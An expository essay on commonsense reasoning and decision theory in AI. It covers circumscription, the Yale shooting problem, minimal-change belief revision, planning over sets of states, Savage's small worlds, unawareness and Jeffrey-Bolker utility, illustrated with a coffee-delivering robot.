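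McCarthy accepted that "a tool can be used unless something prevents it" seems to convey no information, which is the objection philosophers raise against indefinite ceteris paribus clauses. He replied that the sentence suggests making a plan to use the tool. Combined with circumscription, it also leads a program to a definite prediction that may prove wrong.

The prediction is only as reliable as the facts it is based on. A robot that has checked the fuses and one that has never heard of fuses both conclude that nothing will stop the lift. McCarthy therefore distinguished puzzles, where readers can rely on the convention that nothing unmentioned exists, from life, where circumscription yields only a conjecture. Someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and might look for one.

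### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used circumscription to address the frame problem. The main axiom is that a fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, calls this the "common-sense law of inertia". Circumscription then minimizes abnormalities. This one axiom seems to replace all the frame axioms, and nobody has to list the possible causes of each change.

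Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found a simple case in which this fails. It became known as the Yale shooting problem because they worked at Yale. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. The axioms are that loading the gun makes it loaded, and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which counts as an abnormality because their being alive does not persist. No axiom gives waiting any effect.

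At least one abnormality has to occur. If every fact persisted, the gun would still be loaded and the person still alive when the shot was fired, and the shot would then be an abnormality after all. But there are two ways to have just one:

| Future | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | The person stops being alive when shot. |
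| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | The gun stops being loaded during the wait. |

Neither future's abnormalities include all of the other's, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only the conclusions that hold in both, so it establishes only that the person is either dead or alive after the shot. A program that picked one of the two futures could just as well pick the one where the gun becomes unloaded for no known reason.

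The coffee robot would have the same problem. When it hands over the coffee, it no longer holds coffee, and that change counts as one abnormality. A future in which the coffee vanishes in the lift and the robot hands over nothing also has only one. A robot that relied on this method could not conclude that its errand would succeed.

Such a method should sometimes give no answer. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not, these rules don't settle whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. But the result of firing a loaded gun is obvious. Hanks and McDermott also showed that two other nonmonotonic logics give the same two futures, so the problem is not specific to circumscription.

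One repair, proposed by Yoav Shoham, is to prefer futures in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, so that the gun stays loaded until the shot. But Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to expect the gun to be unloaded. The rule also gives odd results when reasoning backwards. If the person turns out to be alive after the loading, two waits and a shot, the rule implies that the gun became unloaded during the second wait, although there is no more evidence for the second wait than for the first.

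Hanks and McDermott argued that the repairs undermined the appeal of circumscription, which was that one simple rule, independent of the subject, would give sensible conclusions. If people first have to decide which conclusions are sensible and then adjust the rule to produce them, the rule does not justify those conclusions. Later proposals made more substantive assumptions. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, held that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about, and McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, used explicit causal knowledge. A successor-state axiom also solves the problem, because someone who knows about guns has listed the actions that can unload one, and waiting is not on the list.

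### Side effects and minimal revision

Actions also have indirect effects. When the robot rides the lift with the coffee, the coffee moves too. If the model has a fluent for the coffee's location and the designer forgets to include it among the effects of riding, the STRIPS convention implies that the coffee is still in the kitchen while the robot holds it upstairs. Determining such indirect effects is called the ramification problem. According to Pollock, striking a match displaces air, slightly warms the atmosphere, very faintly illuminates Alpha Centauri and uses up the match. A planner can usually ignore such effects, but not always. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which matters if the cat is balanced on a board that is about to give way.

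Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith suggested, in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), that a program could work out an action's side effects from general constraints, such as the rule that anything a robot holds is in the same place as the robot. Their "possible worlds" approach starts with a list of sentences about the present, some of which are protected because they state such constraints. To predict the result of an action, the program adds the action's direct effects, removes as few unprotected sentences as it can to restore consistency, and treats the resulting list as the nearest possible world. *Reasoning About Action II* also uses the constraints for the qualification problem. The program computes the action's result while ignoring the relevant constraints, then treats the action as blocked if the result violates one of them.

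These "worlds" are finite lists of sentences, so they are not possible worlds in the philosophers' sense, and more than one list may be nearest. Suppose the list is "the robot is in the kitchen", "the robot holds the coffee" and "the coffee is in the kitchen", and the robot rides up to the office. The first sentence must be removed, and so must one of the other two. Removing the third gives the intended result. Removing the second is an equally small revision, but the robot then arrives without the coffee. Ginsberg and Smith proposed keeping only the sentences that appear in every candidate. The resulting list would contain only "the robot is at the office", which leaves the coffee's location unknown.

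*Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) showed that the method can also lead to false conclusions. In its example, Aunt Agatha is washing dishes while her robot, Tyro, moves things around her living room. The room has two ventilation ducts in the floor, and the television is on the floor.

1. Agatha asks Tyro to put the television on one of the ducts. Her description now includes "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2".
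2. She asks Tyro to put it on duct 1. "The television is on duct 1" is consistent with the earlier sentence, so both stay in the description.
3. She asks Tyro to take it off duct 1. This contradicts "the television is on duct 1", which the method removes. It does not contradict "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2", so that sentence stays.

The description now implies that the television is on duct 2, but it might be on the floor. The "or" sentence was still true at step 2 only because the television was on duct 1. At step 3 the television was no longer there, but the sentence stayed because keeping it made the revision smaller.

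Winslett argued that Ginsberg and Smith had confused the state of the world with the description of that state. A small change in one need not be a small change in the other. Under their method, the outcome can depend on whether a fact appears in the description or merely follows from it. Suppose a newspaper blocks duct 2, and Tyro moves the television onto duct 1. If the description includes "the room is not stuffy", the method allows two results, in which either the room becomes stuffy or the newspaper flies off its duct. If the description omits that sentence but still implies it, the method allows only the first result.

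In Winslett's alternative, the program considers every complete model state that fits the description and changes as few facts as possible in each one. The wording of the description no longer matters, apart from which sentences are protected. But the program still needs a ranking of which changes matter most. Suppose the television and a bird cage block the two ducts, a magazine and a newspaper lie on the floor, and Tyro moves the television to the floor. That duct opens, and the room stops being stuffy. If the newspaper also flew onto the open duct, its location would change, but the duct would stay blocked and the room would stay stuffy, so this counts as a minimal change too. Winslett found six minimal results, only one of which leaves everything else where it was. To select that one, the program has to minimise changes of location before changes in blockage and stuffiness. "Nothing else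 changes" is therefore not definite until someone decides which facts to count and which of them are more likely to stay the same.

### Planning over sets of states

Winslett's method applies an action to every model state that fits a description, so it can work with incomplete knowledge and still preserve what is known. If Agatha does not know whether the television is on duct 2 or on the floor, the program keeps both states and predicts what the next action would do in each. A planner can then look for a *strong* plan, which reaches the goal in every one of these states, or settle for a *weak* plan, which reaches it in at least one. For a coffee robot that does not know whether the lift works, climbing the stairs is a strong plan and riding the lift is a weak one.

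Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013), in *Don't Plan for the Unexpected*, argue that requiring a strong plan, which is guaranteed to succeed, is too strict, while accepting any weak plan, which only might succeed, is too lenient. In their example, someone at the top of a dark basement staircase can reach a light switch but does not know whether the bulb is broken. Going down in the dark is a weak plan. No plan is strong, because the bulb might be broken and the person cannot replace it. The sensible plan is to flick the switch, expecting the light to come on, and then walk down. Andersen et al. therefore rank the possible states by plausibility and look for plans that succeed if each action has its most plausible outcome. They say that considering every outcome is not computationally feasible when the number of possible outside events is "almost endless".

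They also separate two kinds of ignorance. Someone who shuffles a coin under a cup does not know which side is up until they lift the cup. Someone who is about to toss a coin in the open does not know the result either, but will see it as soon as the coin lands. A planner can use this difference to make conditional plans. Before the robot leaves the kitchen, it can plan to take the lift if the lift works and the stairs otherwise, provided it will be able to tell whether the lift works before it has to choose.

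Poole (1998), in *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus, and Conditional Plans*, uses seat belts to illustrate a serious drawback of planning only for the most plausible outcomes. The most plausible outcome of a drive is that there is no accident, with or without a seat belt, so a planner that considers only that outcome has no reason to accept the inconvenience of wearing one. Poole instead combines Reiter's axioms with probabilities and values for all the outcomes. McCarthy had objected that people settle on the normal interpretation of the river puzzle before they consider bridges and sea monsters at all, let alone their probabilities. Both points are sound because they concern different stages. Something has to limit the list of outcomes before anyone can assign probabilities to them, but once an accident is on the list, its low probability is no reason to ignore it.

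Sets and probabilities can express ignorance only about matters within the model's vocabulary. A coffee robot that considers all sixteen model states possible is as ignorant as its model allows, yet it is still certain that it will not spill the coffee in the lift, because its rule for riding excludes spills. Likewise, climbing the stairs is a strong plan only relative to the model, since a locked door on the stairs would defeat it and no state in the set includes one.

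A designer can add a variable for "something else is wrong", much as McCarthy treated whatever might prevent the use of a boat as a kind of thing. A failure rate taken from past lift rides can also account for such problems without representing their causes. Poole recommends including uncertainty that comes from the model's own simplifications. Allowing for unknown problems helps the robot decide whether to rely on the lift, but it gives the robot no reason to look for a fuse or to expect that the same power cut has also stopped the coffee machine.

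### Incomplete beliefs and false ones

Pollock holds that plans sometimes fail because they rest on false beliefs, but much more often because they rest on incomplete ones. He gives no count of failures to support this, but argues that people never know everything relevant to a plan, even a plan to walk across a room, since a cat may run underfoot.

Incomplete beliefs and false beliefs are hard to separate in the systems described here, because the systems' assumptions turn gaps into false beliefs. Suppose a power cut stops the lift just before the robot gets in. The robot's model omits the power supply, so its beliefs are incomplete. But its successor-state axiom also implies that the lift will still be working, which is false. The distinction still matters for repairs. Telling the robot that the lift is not working today corrects the false belief, but the robot will make the same mistake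 at the next power cut unless someone adds the power supply to its model.

Pollock also argues that designers cannot prevent such failures by preparing better lists of preconditions and effects. To feed a cat, a person can normally open a tin, put the food in a bowl and put the bowl in front of the cat. This won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, is unconscious or is afraid of the dishwasher. To list only the relevant conditions, a designer must know which ones will matter for this particular plan, which requires having more or less solved the planning problem already. People avoid this by reasoning about the facts as they plan. They consider only the complications they think likely and the consequences they currently care about, and they look for plans that will probably succeed, not guaranteed ones.

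This makes better use of what an agent knows, but the agent can consider how likely a complication is only if it can already represent it. McCarthy argued in a 1990 paper that every context has unstated presuppositions, so no context is general enough to avoid them. In his example, a reasoner has a built-in version of Boyle's law that omits temperature. If the reasoner discovers that temperature also matters, it has to move to a more general context that includes it. McCarthy wanted tools that would let a program do this, and described the ideas for them as tentative.

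## Decisions in small worlds

An agent must choose even when it cannot think of every complication, and decision theory describes how it can weigh the outcomes it does think of. The classic version is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). Savage defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant, but admitted that people can apply the theory only to much simpler descriptions of their situation, which he called small worlds.

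### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's framework, the agent does not know which of several states is the true one. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act assigns one consequence to each state. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten:

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
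| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The cook gives each state a probability and each consequence a utility, a number that measures how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates will choose as if maximising expected utility. One postulate requires people comparing two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same consequence.

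A plan with several steps, such as "break the egg into the bowl, and if that ruins the omelet, have toast", counts as a single act. Savage treats uncertainty about an act's consequences as uncertainty about the state of the world. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage splits each state in two, according to whether it would. Every act then has a definite consequence in each of the four resulting states.

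Every way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act, so the postulates also apply to acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce names two main problems with Savage's theorem: it uses "constant" acts, which have the same consequence in every state, and it cannot handle small-world decisions.

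### Small worlds and the grand world

The "world" in this theory is whatever the agent is uncertain about, from a single egg to the history of the universe. Suppose a box of twelve eggs, each either good or rotten, contains one brown egg. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the world of that one egg. In the world of the whole box, which has 2¹² = 4,096 states, the same sentence is true in 2¹¹ = 2,048 of them. A small-world state is therefore a set of states of a larger world, much as each state of the coffee robot's model covers many world-states. The grand world is the fully detailed one that all the small worlds simplify.

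Savage contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap" with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first proverb to its extreme would mean choosing one policy for the rest of your life, with a response to everything that might happen. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead isolate a simple problem and plan ahead only within it. Savage could not say how they should select these problems, and suspected it was a matter of judgement and experience.

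Isolating a problem simplifies its consequences as well as its states. Savage imagines Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The value of each option depends on later events, although it is natural to treat all three as definite rewards. The convertible is fragile, which is worth putting up with only if Jones gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for. If someone in the family falls ill, he may need the money, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad to have bought either car. Owning the convertible is a consequence in Jones's small world, but in the grand world it is an act, with different results in different states.

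Shafer treated the omelet the same way in *Savage Revisited* (1986), according to Drechsler's *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (2012). If a guest can taste whether eggs are less than 36 hours old, "six-egg omelet" splits into two results, a superior omelet if the eggs are fresh and an ordinary one if they are stale. Savage doubted that anyone could describe a consequence so fully that no uncertainty about its value remained.

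### Splitting a state can reverse the choice

Suppose the coffee robot gives each outcome a value, with higher values being better. Taking the lift has a value of 10 if the lift works and −10 if it is broken, and the lift works with probability 0.9. The stairs have a value of 6 in either case. The expected value of the lift is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the robot chooses the lift.

But a working lift may be empty or crowded, and a crowd may jostle the robot and spill the coffee. A finer model splits the first state in two:

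| State | Probability | Value of taking the lift | Value of taking the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift works and is empty | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Lift works but is crowded | 0.3 | −2 | 6 |
| Lift is broken | 0.1 | −10 | 6 |

The lift is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4, so the stairs are better. The probability that the lift works is still 0.9, and nothing in the building has changed. The coarse model was wrong because it gave "works" the value of a ride in an empty lift. The correct value was the average over both kinds of ride, (0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2)) ÷ 0.9 = 6. With that value, the coarse calculation gives 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4, and the robot takes the stairs without considering crowds separately.

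The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on be the coarse states, and let *v*(*a*, *B*) be the value that the coarse model assigns to act *a* in state *B*. The coarse value of the act is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*B*) × *v*(*a*, *B*),

where the sum covers all the coarse states. The finer model gives the act a value *u*(*a*, *s*) in each finer state *s*. Grouping the finer states by the coarse state they belong to gives

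*U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*B*) × (the average of *u*(*a*, *s*) within *B*),

where the average weights each *s* by its probability given *B*. The two calculations agree if every *v*(*a*, *B*) equals the corresponding average.

The robot can also choose correctly without exact agreement. Let *d*(*a*) = *V*(*a*) − *U*(*a*) be the amount by which the coarse model overrates act *a*. If the coarse model prefers *a* to *b*, the finer model agrees exactly when

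*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) > *d*(*a*) − *d*(*b*).

In the example, the coarse model values the lift at 8 and the stairs at 6, so the lift leads by 2. But the model overestimates the lift by 8 − 4.4 = 3.6 and does not overestimate the stairs. This error is larger than the lead, so the lift is the wrong choice. If the model had overestimated both routes by 3.6, the lift would have been the right choice.

The robot cannot check this condition using the coarse model alone. The average for "works" depends on how often a working lift is crowded and how bad a crowded ride is, and the coarse model includes neither. The robot could estimate the average from ratings of past deliveries, just as it can estimate a failure rate from past rides. But that average would be misleading on the morning of a conference, when most rides are crowded, and the robot could not anticipate this.

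Adding crowds to the model may not be enough either. If a working lift is crowded with probability *q*, the lift has an expected value of 8 − 10.8*q*, so the stairs are better whenever *q* is above about 0.19. A robot that knows only that *q* is between 0.1 and 0.4 cannot tell which route has the higher expected value. Drechsler calls this kind of uncertainty ambiguity and argues that Savage's theory is too restrictive for it. Robust choice rules are one response.

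The finer model is also a small world. If the stairs are wet with probability 0.2, and a fall would make that route worth −10, the value of taking the stairs is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.8, and the lift at 4.4 is the better choice again. Adding detail therefore does not steadily improve the robot's decision. The robot may choose correctly with a coarse model, wrongly with a finer one, and correctly again with one that is finer still.

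### Bets that give the wrong probabilities

Savage also found that a small world can satisfy the postulates and still misrepresent the grand world, by having different probabilities. Its utilities, to his surprise, always match. The probabilities can differ because the theory infers them from preferences between bets. It treats someone who would rather win a prize if A happens than if B happens as thinking that A is more likely.

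Suppose Jones thinks that a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely. A convertible would be worth 3 to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a rainy one, and winning nothing is worth 0. A bet that wins him a convertible if the summer is sunny is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, and a bet that wins him one if it is rainy is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. If "a convertible" is a single consequence with one value in his small world, the first bet can be worth three times as much as the second only if sun is three times as likely as rain. The theory then assigns sun a probability of ¾, although Jones believes it is ½.

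In Savage's own, more abstract example, the grand-world states are the points of a square with sides of length 1, all equally likely, and the small world records only how far a point is from the left edge. Every prize is a multiple of a single positive function *h*, whose value may vary across the square. The probability density that the small world assigns to a vertical line is the average of *h* along that line divided by the average of *h* over the whole square. This density is correct only if *h* has the same average on almost every vertical line. If *h* is four times the distance from the left edge, it averages 3 in the right half and 1 in the left half, so the right half gets a probability of ¾, as the sunny summer did.

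With these distorted probabilities, Jones would still rank bets on convertibles correctly. A convertible is worth 2 to him on average, and ¾ × 2 is 1.5, the true value of the bet on sun. He makes mistakes when he combines numbers from different sources. If he multiplies a weather service's probability of ½ by his average value of 2 for the convertible, he will value both bets at 1 and miss the difference between them. If he uses the ¾ from his bets on convertibles to value a bet on sun with a cash prize, he will pay too much for it.

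To rule this out, Savage required that for any two prizes *f* and *g* and any small-world event *B* with a probability above zero,

E(*f* − *g* | *B*) = E(*f* − *g*),

where E is the expected value in the grand world. In other words, learning that *B* is true must not change how much better one prize is than the other. This is plausible for a lottery, since the value of a car rarely depends on which ticket someone draws from a drum. But Savage conceded that nobody could verify the condition in general without "taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought there was little chance of being misled, but called his failure to find a usable test a ground for caution.

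The danger is probably greater in planning than in lotteries. A planner usually pays attention to the weather or the state of the lift because these affect how good the results of its actions will be.

### When a coarse decision is good enough

Joyce answers that a coarse decision can be rational if the agent has good reason to regard it as an estimate of what it would decide in the grand world. The agent need not deliberate in full, but it must be reasonable to expect that doing so would favour the same act. By this standard, the robot's original choice of the lift was rational only if it had some reason to think that the average for working lifts was about 10.

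Joyce also used small worlds to criticise David Lewis's causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. The theory's states are supposed to describe completely how everything the agent cares about depends on what the agent does, but people do not have such states to work with. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) accepts that causal decision theory must apply to small-world decisions, and proposes a version that draws on causal models. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions, avoids the problem in a different way.

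Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, identified conditions under which the choice is sure to survive. They describe the world with yes-or-no propositions, such as "a hurricane hits Galveston" and "the decision-maker buys flood insurance for her house in Houston". The agent considers only some of these. Let *x* be the part of the outcome that depends on the propositions she considers, and *y* the part that depends on the rest. Their conditions are:

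- Utility has the form *u*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) + *k* × *f*(*x*) × *g*(*y*), where *k* is a constant and both 1 + *k* × *f*(*x*) and 1 + *k* × *g*(*y*) are always positive.
- The uncertain events she considers are statistically independent of those she does not.

Expected utility is then E(*g*) + E(*f*) × (1 + *k* × E(*g*)). The last factor is positive, so whatever happens with *y*, the best choice is the one with the highest E(*f*), which she can calculate in her small world. If *k* is zero, she does not need independence. Under these conditions, she can also become aware of more propositions over time without concluding that her earlier choices were mistaken, provided she judges them by the information she had when she made them.

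A homeowner meets the utility condition if her gains and losses are all in money and simply add up, and if her willingness to take a particular gamble does not change as she gets richer. She can decide about flood insurance without considering a bet she will later make on a football match. But if she has overlooked that a flood would also ruin her business, independence fails, and insurance may be worth more to her than she thinks.

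The crowded lift violates the utility condition. Under the formula, an unconsidered matter can never reverse the order of two options, but the lift is better than the stairs when it is empty and worse when it is crowded. A robot that has never thought of crowds cannot discover this violation, because it would have to know what it is leaving out. The result is more useful to a designer, who can ask which omitted features affect all the options alike and which affect only some.

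Binmore (2017) is stricter, concluding in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's theory belongs only in small worlds. Many economists hold that a rational agent always has probabilities for everything and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on new information. Binmore compares them to people who insist on flat geometry after learning that the Earth is round. Flat geometry is almost exactly right for a triangle in a field, but the angles of a triangle drawn across a continent add up to noticeably more than 180 degrees.

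Binmore argues that an agent's probabilities start as gut feelings. The agent imagines each piece of information that might arrive, considers what it would then believe, and adjusts the original feelings until everything is consistent. Mechanical updating makes sense only after this. In a game with fixed rules, an agent may be able to complete the process, and Binmore has no objection to using the theory there. An agent can't complete it in science or finance, because nobody can list the discoveries and crises to come.

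*Making decisions in large worlds* uses "small" differently from Savage. For Savage, a small world is one that neglects distinctions, so the robot's model is small however complicated the building is. The paper calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. An office building is large in this sense, since no robot can plan a response in advance to everything that might happen there. Binmore's warning is sound, but following it strictly would leave the robot in the kitchen with no method for choosing a route. He does accept the use of probabilities that have worked well in similar cases, so the robot could rely on a long record of rides.

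Shafer holds that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences that go with them. He rejects the idea that a small world is a simplified copy of a grand world that already contains the agent's true probabilities and preferences, and according to Drechsler he called the grand world "an outrageous fiction". He therefore regards a calculation of expected utility as an argument by analogy, which compares the agent's problem to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better.

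The analogy is weak for the coarse lift decision, because a gambler knows what each ticket pays, but "the lift works" has no fixed payoff. Shafer's account explains how the robot can reason sensibly without preferences about the grand world. That does not make all constructions equally good, because the crowd will spill the coffee whether or not the robot's model includes the crowd. But we needed only one slightly finer model, not a complete description of the world, to show that the coarse decision was mistaken.

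### Contingencies missing from the state space

The coarse lift model neglected the distinction between crowded and uncrowded lifts, but its states still covered every case because both kinds of lift are working. Savage distinguished neglecting a distinction from leaving some states out altogether, which he thought might be useful when the agent considers them virtually impossible. An agent may also leave out a state because it has never thought of it. Suppose the robot's two states are "the lift carries me up" and "the lift has broken down". If movers have reserved a working lift for the morning, neither is true. Drechsler calls the possibility of such gaps state space uncertainty.

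A robot whose model leaves out reservations has no belief about whether the lift is reserved. Adding a "reserved" state with a probability of zero would not represent this, because the robot would then be certain that nobody has reserved the lift.

In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the difficulty goes deeper. They considered models in which a single set of states represents both the world and what the agent knows, and proposed three conditions on being unaware of something. An agent that is unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular thing. And an agent that is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it. Standard models of knowledge add that an agent knows whatever is true in every state. These assumptions lead to a contradiction:

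1. Suppose that in some state the robot is unaware of reservations. Let *W* be the statement "the robot is unaware of reservations".
2. The robot is then unaware of *W* as well, so it does not know that it does not know *W*.
3. But the robot never knows *W*, so "the robot does not know *W*" is true in every state.
4. The robot knows whatever is true in every state, so it does know that it does not know *W*, which contradicts step 2.

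Therefore, no agent in such a model can be unaware of anything. Dropping the assumption behind step 4 does not help much. If the agent still knows every consequence of each thing it knows, being unaware of even one thing means it knows nothing.

The theorem allows for real agents who are unaware of some things. To model them, though, a theorist needs more than one set of states, such as a full set for an outside observer and a coarser or shorter one for the agent. In Grant and Quiggin's model, for example, the agent's states can be complete relative to its own vocabulary even though the word "reserved" occurs only in the observer's.

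What should the robot believe when someone tells it about reservations? Bayes' rule cannot answer this, because the rule only redistributes probability among states that were already in the model. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", under which the old states keep their relative probabilities and give up some of their total to the new one. The robot had 0.9 for a lift that carries it up and 0.1 for a breakdown. If it now gives "reserved" a probability of 0.1, the remaining 0.9 divides in the same ratio of nine to one:

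| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carries the robot up | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Lift has broken down | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Lift is reserved | not in the model | 0.1 |

The rule does not determine how probable the new state is, and the choice may depend on that. Suppose a reserved lift is as bad as a broken one, at −10, and we again ignore crowds. With the probabilities in the table, the lift is worth 8.1 − 0.9 − 1 = 6.2, slightly more than the stairs at 6. If "reserved" has probability *r*, the lift is worth 8(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 8 − 18*r*, so the stairs are better when *r* is above one ninth.

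The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that the old ratios should always stay the same. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner entering a close friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although both possibilities were there from the start, because a party would explain the visit and fits friendship but not an affair. Binmore likewise thinks that an agent could reasonably reverse its view of which of two events is more likely if it receives information whose implications it had not thought through in advance.

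An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can add a catch-all state, like the variable for "something else is wrong" in a planning program. Suppose the robot gives this state a probability of 0.05, because about one errand in twenty has gone wrong in some unforeseen way. The other states keep the remaining 0.95, and across them the lift leads by 0.95 × (8 − 6) = 1.9 points. The catch-all would reverse the choice only if unforeseen events made the lift worse than the stairs by more than 1.9 ÷ 0.05 = 38 points on average. Since the gap between a perfect ride and a broken lift is only 20 points, the robot has some reason to stay with the lift.

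But an unforeseen event may be much worse than anything in the model. If the robot could be trapped in the lift during a fire, for example, a gap of 38 points may be far too small. The one-in-twenty figure is also reliable only if surprises remain about as frequent as before, which a robot that has just moved to another building has little reason to expect.

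## Preferences over propositions instead of worlds

An agent that never represents a whole world cannot prefer one whole world to another, so its preferences must be about something less specific. Savage's theory assigns values to consequences, which must be described fully enough to leave no uncertainty about their value. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that does not need such consequences. It assigns both probability and value to propositions, such as "the robot delivers coffee", no matter how many details they leave open.

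One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that the value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely the swimmer is to drown. Jeffrey and Bolker treat all values as depending on probabilities in this way.

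### Desirability as an average

Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability, which is how good things would be on average if the proposition were true. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

*U*(A or B) = [*P*(A) × *U*(A) + *P*(B) × *U*(B)] ÷ [*P*(A) + *P*(B)].

Suppose the coffee robot gives "I deliver hot coffee" a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10, and "I deliver lukewarm coffee" a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 2. "I deliver coffee" then has a desirability of (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.4 = 8. The robot can also divide the hot deliveries into those with a lid (probability 0.2, desirability 11) and those without (probability 0.1, desirability 8). Their probability-weighted average is (2.2 + 0.8) ÷ 0.3 = 10, so the desirabilities of "I deliver hot coffee" and "I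 deliver coffee" stay the same.

The robot can start from a judgement at any level of detail, since the formula requires only that judgements at different levels be consistent. It therefore doesn't need any most specific propositions. Bolker's axioms rule them out, because they require the propositions to form an atomless algebra, in which every proposition divides into more specific ones. Broome still thinks of propositions as sets of worlds, so the theory is compatible with the existence of worlds, but it never assigns a value to a single world.

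Atomlessness is an idealisation too, since no machine could store separate values for infinitely many propositions. The averaging formula works in a finite algebra like the robot's, but Bolker's main theorem does not cover finite algebras.

### What the preferences leave undetermined

That theorem starts from preferences alone. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented by probabilities and desirabilities. The agent must rank all propositions except contradictions, and the ranking must be continuous. Under the *averaging* axiom, if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" between them.

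The *impartiality* axiom concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and C is incompatible with both and better than either. If A is more probable than B, "A or C" is less desirable than "B or C", because C makes up a smaller share of its probability. If the two combinations are equally desirable, A and B must be equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same result whichever C the agent uses, including one worse than A and B. Broome concedes that this explanation already assumes expected utility theory, which the axioms are supposed to justify, but finds the same fault in Savage's postulate for comparing probabilities.

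Savage's test relies on bets that can attach any prize to any event, including impossible bets, such as one that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's agent only combines propositions with "or", and the propositions keep the relative probabilities the agent already gives them. The agent never has to imagine impossible bets, but it also has fewer preferences from which anyone could work out its probabilities.

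As a result, the preferences usually fit more than one set of probabilities. Suppose the robot thinks the lift is as likely to work as not, with a desirability of 1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. Now multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + *U*/2, where *U* is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number:

| Proposition | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
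|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift works | ½ | 1 | ¾ | ⅔ |
| The lift is broken | ½ | −1 | ¼ | −2 |

If every original desirability was well above −2, the new numbers satisfy the averaging formula and rank all propositions in the same order. So nobody could tell from the robot's preferences whether it considers a working lift as likely as a broken one or three times as likely. Preferences fix probabilities only for an agent whose desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

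The choice between the two sets of numbers hardly matters for ranking propositions, because both give the same ranking. But anyone who wants to compare the robot's probabilities with a maintenance record would need evidence about its beliefs beyond its preferences to choose between the two sets.

### Acts as propositions

Savage kept acts, states and consequences separate. Jeffrey treats them all as propositions, and an act is one that the agent can make true at will. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, notes that rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances. Jeffrey's theory also allows the value of a consequence to depend on the state, and the probability of a state to depend on the act. For example, someone deciding whether to buy health insurance may value money differently when ill, and may take fewer precautions once insured.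 To apply Savage's theory, they would have to redescribe the problem until neither dependence remained.

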